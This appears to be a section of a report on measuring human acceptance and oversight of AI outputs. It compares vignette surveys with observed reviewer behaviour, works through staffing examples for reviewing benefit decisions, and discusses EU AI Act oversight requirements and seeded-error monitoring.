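When a government wants to know whether people accept an algorithm in, say, parole decisions, it needs to measure their attitudes, and people who will never operate the system are the right respondents. Spillner and colleagues similarly advise developers to measure behavior if they want effective collaboration, but also users' perceptions if they want acceptability.

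Surveys can still get acceptance wrong. The percentage of people who accept a system matters here, as well as the difference between two vignettes, so there is good reason to pay for a random sample instead of an opt-in panel. The description also has to match the planned use, including whether an official can overrule the algorithm, because people object much less to systems with limited autonomy.

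Survey findings also depend on whether the question asks what people prefer or what they would accept. Most people in the six-country survey by Kaiser and colleagues preferred a human to an algorithm. But a person might prefer that a human handle their tax return and still accept an algorithm that does it in a day and allows appeals. A government that treats a preference for humans as a rejection of algorithms might abandon a service that most people would tolerate.

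Irlenbusch notes that resistance to AI can express principled concerns about agency or dignity, which evidence of accuracy wouldn't answer. Giving people more information therefore won't always overcome their objections. Majority support isn't enough to justify deploying a system if the people it judges are a small group who reject it. Researchers should survey that group separately, because a national sample will contain very few of its members.

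### Deciding how many outputs people should review

A survey can mislead a manager who has to staff a review team. In an invented example, an AI decides 1,000 benefit claims a day and gets 100 of them (10 percent) wrong. The agency's reviewers say in a vignette study that they would accept 40 percent of wrong outputs, but when the agency observes them at work, they accept 70 percent. If they review every case, 70 errors a day get through instead of the 40 that the survey predicted.

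Suppose each reviewer can check 120 cases a day, and the agency wants no more than 50 errors to get through. If reviewers check a randomly chosen share *f* of the cases and accept a share *o* of the wrong outputs they see, then

$$\text{errors that get through} = 100 \times \bigl(1 - f\,(1 - o)\bigr)$$

| Plan | Reviewers needed | Errors that get through if reviewers accept 40% | Errors that get through if reviewers accept 70% |
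|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Review 840 cases once | 7 | 50 | 75 |
| Review every case once | 9 | 40 | 70 |
| Two people review every case separately | 17 | 16 | 49 |

A manager who relies on the survey hires seven reviewers and expects 50 errors a day, but gets 75. Keeping errors to 50 a day would take 17 reviewers.

Even 17 reviewers might not be enough, because the last row assumes that the second reviewer's misses are unrelated to the first's. Suppose instead that no reviewer can detect 50 of the errors, and that each reviewer accepts 40 percent of the other 50. One review then lets 70 errors through, as the agency observed, but a second review only reduces this to 58, and further reviews could not reduce it below 50. If the AI were improved so that it got 7 percent of cases wrong, and reviewers still accepted 70 percent of its errors, nine reviewers would let 49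 through.

The better estimate can also be a reason to hire fewer people. Suppose the agency has no fixed target and hires reviewers only if they save more than they cost. A reviewer who checks 120 cases a day sees about 12 errors. Based on the survey, they would catch 7.2 of them, but in practice they catch 3.6. If an uncaught error costs $60, a reviewer saves $432 a day by the survey estimate but only $216 in practice. If a reviewer costs $300 a day, an agency relying on the survey would hire one even though the reviewer would cost more than they save.

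### Claiming that human oversight will catch errors

Some organizations must also justify their oversight to a regulator. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

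A survey can show whether reviewers know about automation bias, so it is relevant evidence for the awareness requirement, but it doesn't show that they resist the bias. Reviewers in the benefits agency could all answer a question about over-reliance correctly and still accept 70 percent of the wrong outputs. A provider that wants to show effective oversight needs to measure how many wrong outputs reviewers catch.

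For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, the law requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although it allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The benefit of a second check depends heavily on whether the two people tend to miss the same errors, which a survey can't measure.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the law, such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

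The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the new dates in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems on the market before the rules apply generally fall under them only if their design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

According to the law firm Arthur Cox, under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer doesn't change whether a system counts as high-risk. High-risk systems must have human oversight.

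Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or specify what evidence a provider should present. European standards may fill some of the gap. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonized standards can give companies that follow them a presumption of conformity with the law. The Commission has requested a standard on human oversight, but the Serbian standards institute's entry for the draft, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026), does not list it as harmonized.

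Providers must also keep monitoring their systems after launch. The law firm Steptoe reports that the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by September 2, 2027. Until regulators explain what evidence they will accept, records of how many errors reviewers caught seem a safer basis for claiming effective oversight than reviewers' statements about how carefully they check.

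### Would a laboratory experiment do better?

Laboratory experiments may predict behavior at work no better than surveys do. The experiments usually leave out accountability, even when they pay participants for accuracy. Irlenbusch, whose review of the field draws largely on experiments, treats them as evidence about mechanisms, not as estimates that apply everywhere.

The review by Raees and Papangelis gives further reasons for doubt. Its 22 studies relied mostly on novices, and seven used a simulated AI. In 20, participants decided in more than one step, typically giving their own answer before seeing the AI's, but many workplace tools show their answer immediately.

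Experiments on the same workflow can produce opposite results. Spillner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which asking people to answer first reduced over-reliance more than giving them an explanation did. Their own experiment found that answering first increased over-reliance. A hospital relying on only one of these papers could have adopted the wrong workflow. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, attempts to improve people's reliance helped in seven cases, backfired in five and had no clear effect in six.

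Unlike a vignette survey, an experiment records whether people accept wrong outputs, but this may matter little if the participants, task and AI all differ from those in the workplace. A vignette survey of a hospital's own radiologists might be better than an experiment with online novices at predicting which scans the radiologists will want to read themselves. Hardly anyone has compared both methods with the same people's behavior at work, so this objection is hard to dismiss.

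Organizations therefore have good reason to collect evidence on how their own staff use their own system. Observing everyone is expensive, but they can survey many people and observe a few of them.

### A study that connects the survey to behavior

A bridging study measures how closely survey answers match behavior in one setting, so that the organization knows which answers it can use. It has five steps.

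1. **Run the vignette** with the people who will use the system. Ask about the same quantity that the real task will measure, such as the share of wrong outputs they expect to accept, and vary the design features that are still undecided.
2. **Run the real task** with a random subsample a few weeks later. Use the actual AI, a normal workload and cases with known answers. The delay guards against the question-behavior effect.
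3. **Compare the two** on each of the four meanings of "predict".
4. **Correct the survey estimates** where the comparison supports it.
5. **Monitor after launch** by adding known errors to the reviewers' normal work.

Each comparison in the third step bears on a different decision:

| Question | If the answer is yes, the survey can help decide |
|---|---|
| Do reviewers accept as many wrong outputs as they said they would? | How many reviewers to hire |
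| Does a design that lowers stated acceptance of wrong outputs also lower actual acceptance? | Which design to use |
| Do the reviewers who expected to accept more wrong outputs do so? | Whom to train first |
| Do reviewers accept the most errors in the types of case where they expected to? | Where to add a second review |

A small subsample can't answer all four questions equally well. In Spillner's experiment, the standard deviation of people's switch rates was 26 percentage points. If the benefits agency's reviewers vary as much in how often they accept wrong outputs, observing 60 of them would give the average to within about 7 points, which is enough to tell a 70 percent acceptance rate from a 40 percent one. But the difference between two designs, each used by 30 reviewers, would be uncertain by about 13 points, so a useful improvement of 5 points would probably go unnoticed.

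The simplest correction adds the gap found in the subsample to the survey figure. If the 60 people expected to accept 40 percent and actually accepted 70, the agency adds 30 points to the survey's average. But it could get nearly the same estimate by ignoring the survey and using the 60 observations alone. The best linear combination of the two sources has a variance of about

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1-\rho^2}{n} + \frac{\rho^2}{N}\right)$$

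where *n* is the number of people observed, *N* is the number surveyed, *σ* is the standard deviation of the behavior, and *ρ* is the correlation between people's survey answers and their behavior. In Spillner's experiment, trust and switch rate correlated at 0.25. If *ρ* is that low, surveying 600 people and observing 60 of them is about as precise as observing 64 people without a survey. With the correlation of 0.67 from the second ship experiment, it would be like observing 101.

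Correcting survey results is more useful for options that the agency surveyed but couldn't test. Suppose the vignette covered eight screen designs and the real task only two. If actual acceptance was about 30 points higher than stated acceptance for both, adding 30 points to the other six is a reasonable guess. If the gaps were 15 and 45 points, the agency shouldn't correct the untested designs, because it doesn't know which gap applies to them.

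The known errors in the last step, which researchers call seeded errors, work like the blocked proposals in habituation testing. If the benefits agency seeds ten a day, it will have 200 after 20 working days, enough to estimate an acceptance rate of 70 percent to within about six points. To get the same precision from the AI's own errors, experts would have to recheck about 2,000 cases to find 200 errors.

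Errors planted to test reviewers must be as hard to spot as the AI's real ones, or the test will overstate how many real errors reviewers catch. One way to do this is to copy AI errors that experts found in earlier checks. Reviewers who know that errors are being planted may also check more carefully. This helps if the planting is permanent, but the catch rate from a two-month trial may fall once the trial ends.

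The agency should also keep estimating how often the AI is wrong, because reviewers may become less careful as it improves. If an update halves the error rate to 5 percent and reviewers start accepting 80 percent of wrong outputs, the number of errors getting through would fall from 70 to 40 a day, even though oversight would seem to be getting worse if judged by seeded errors alone.
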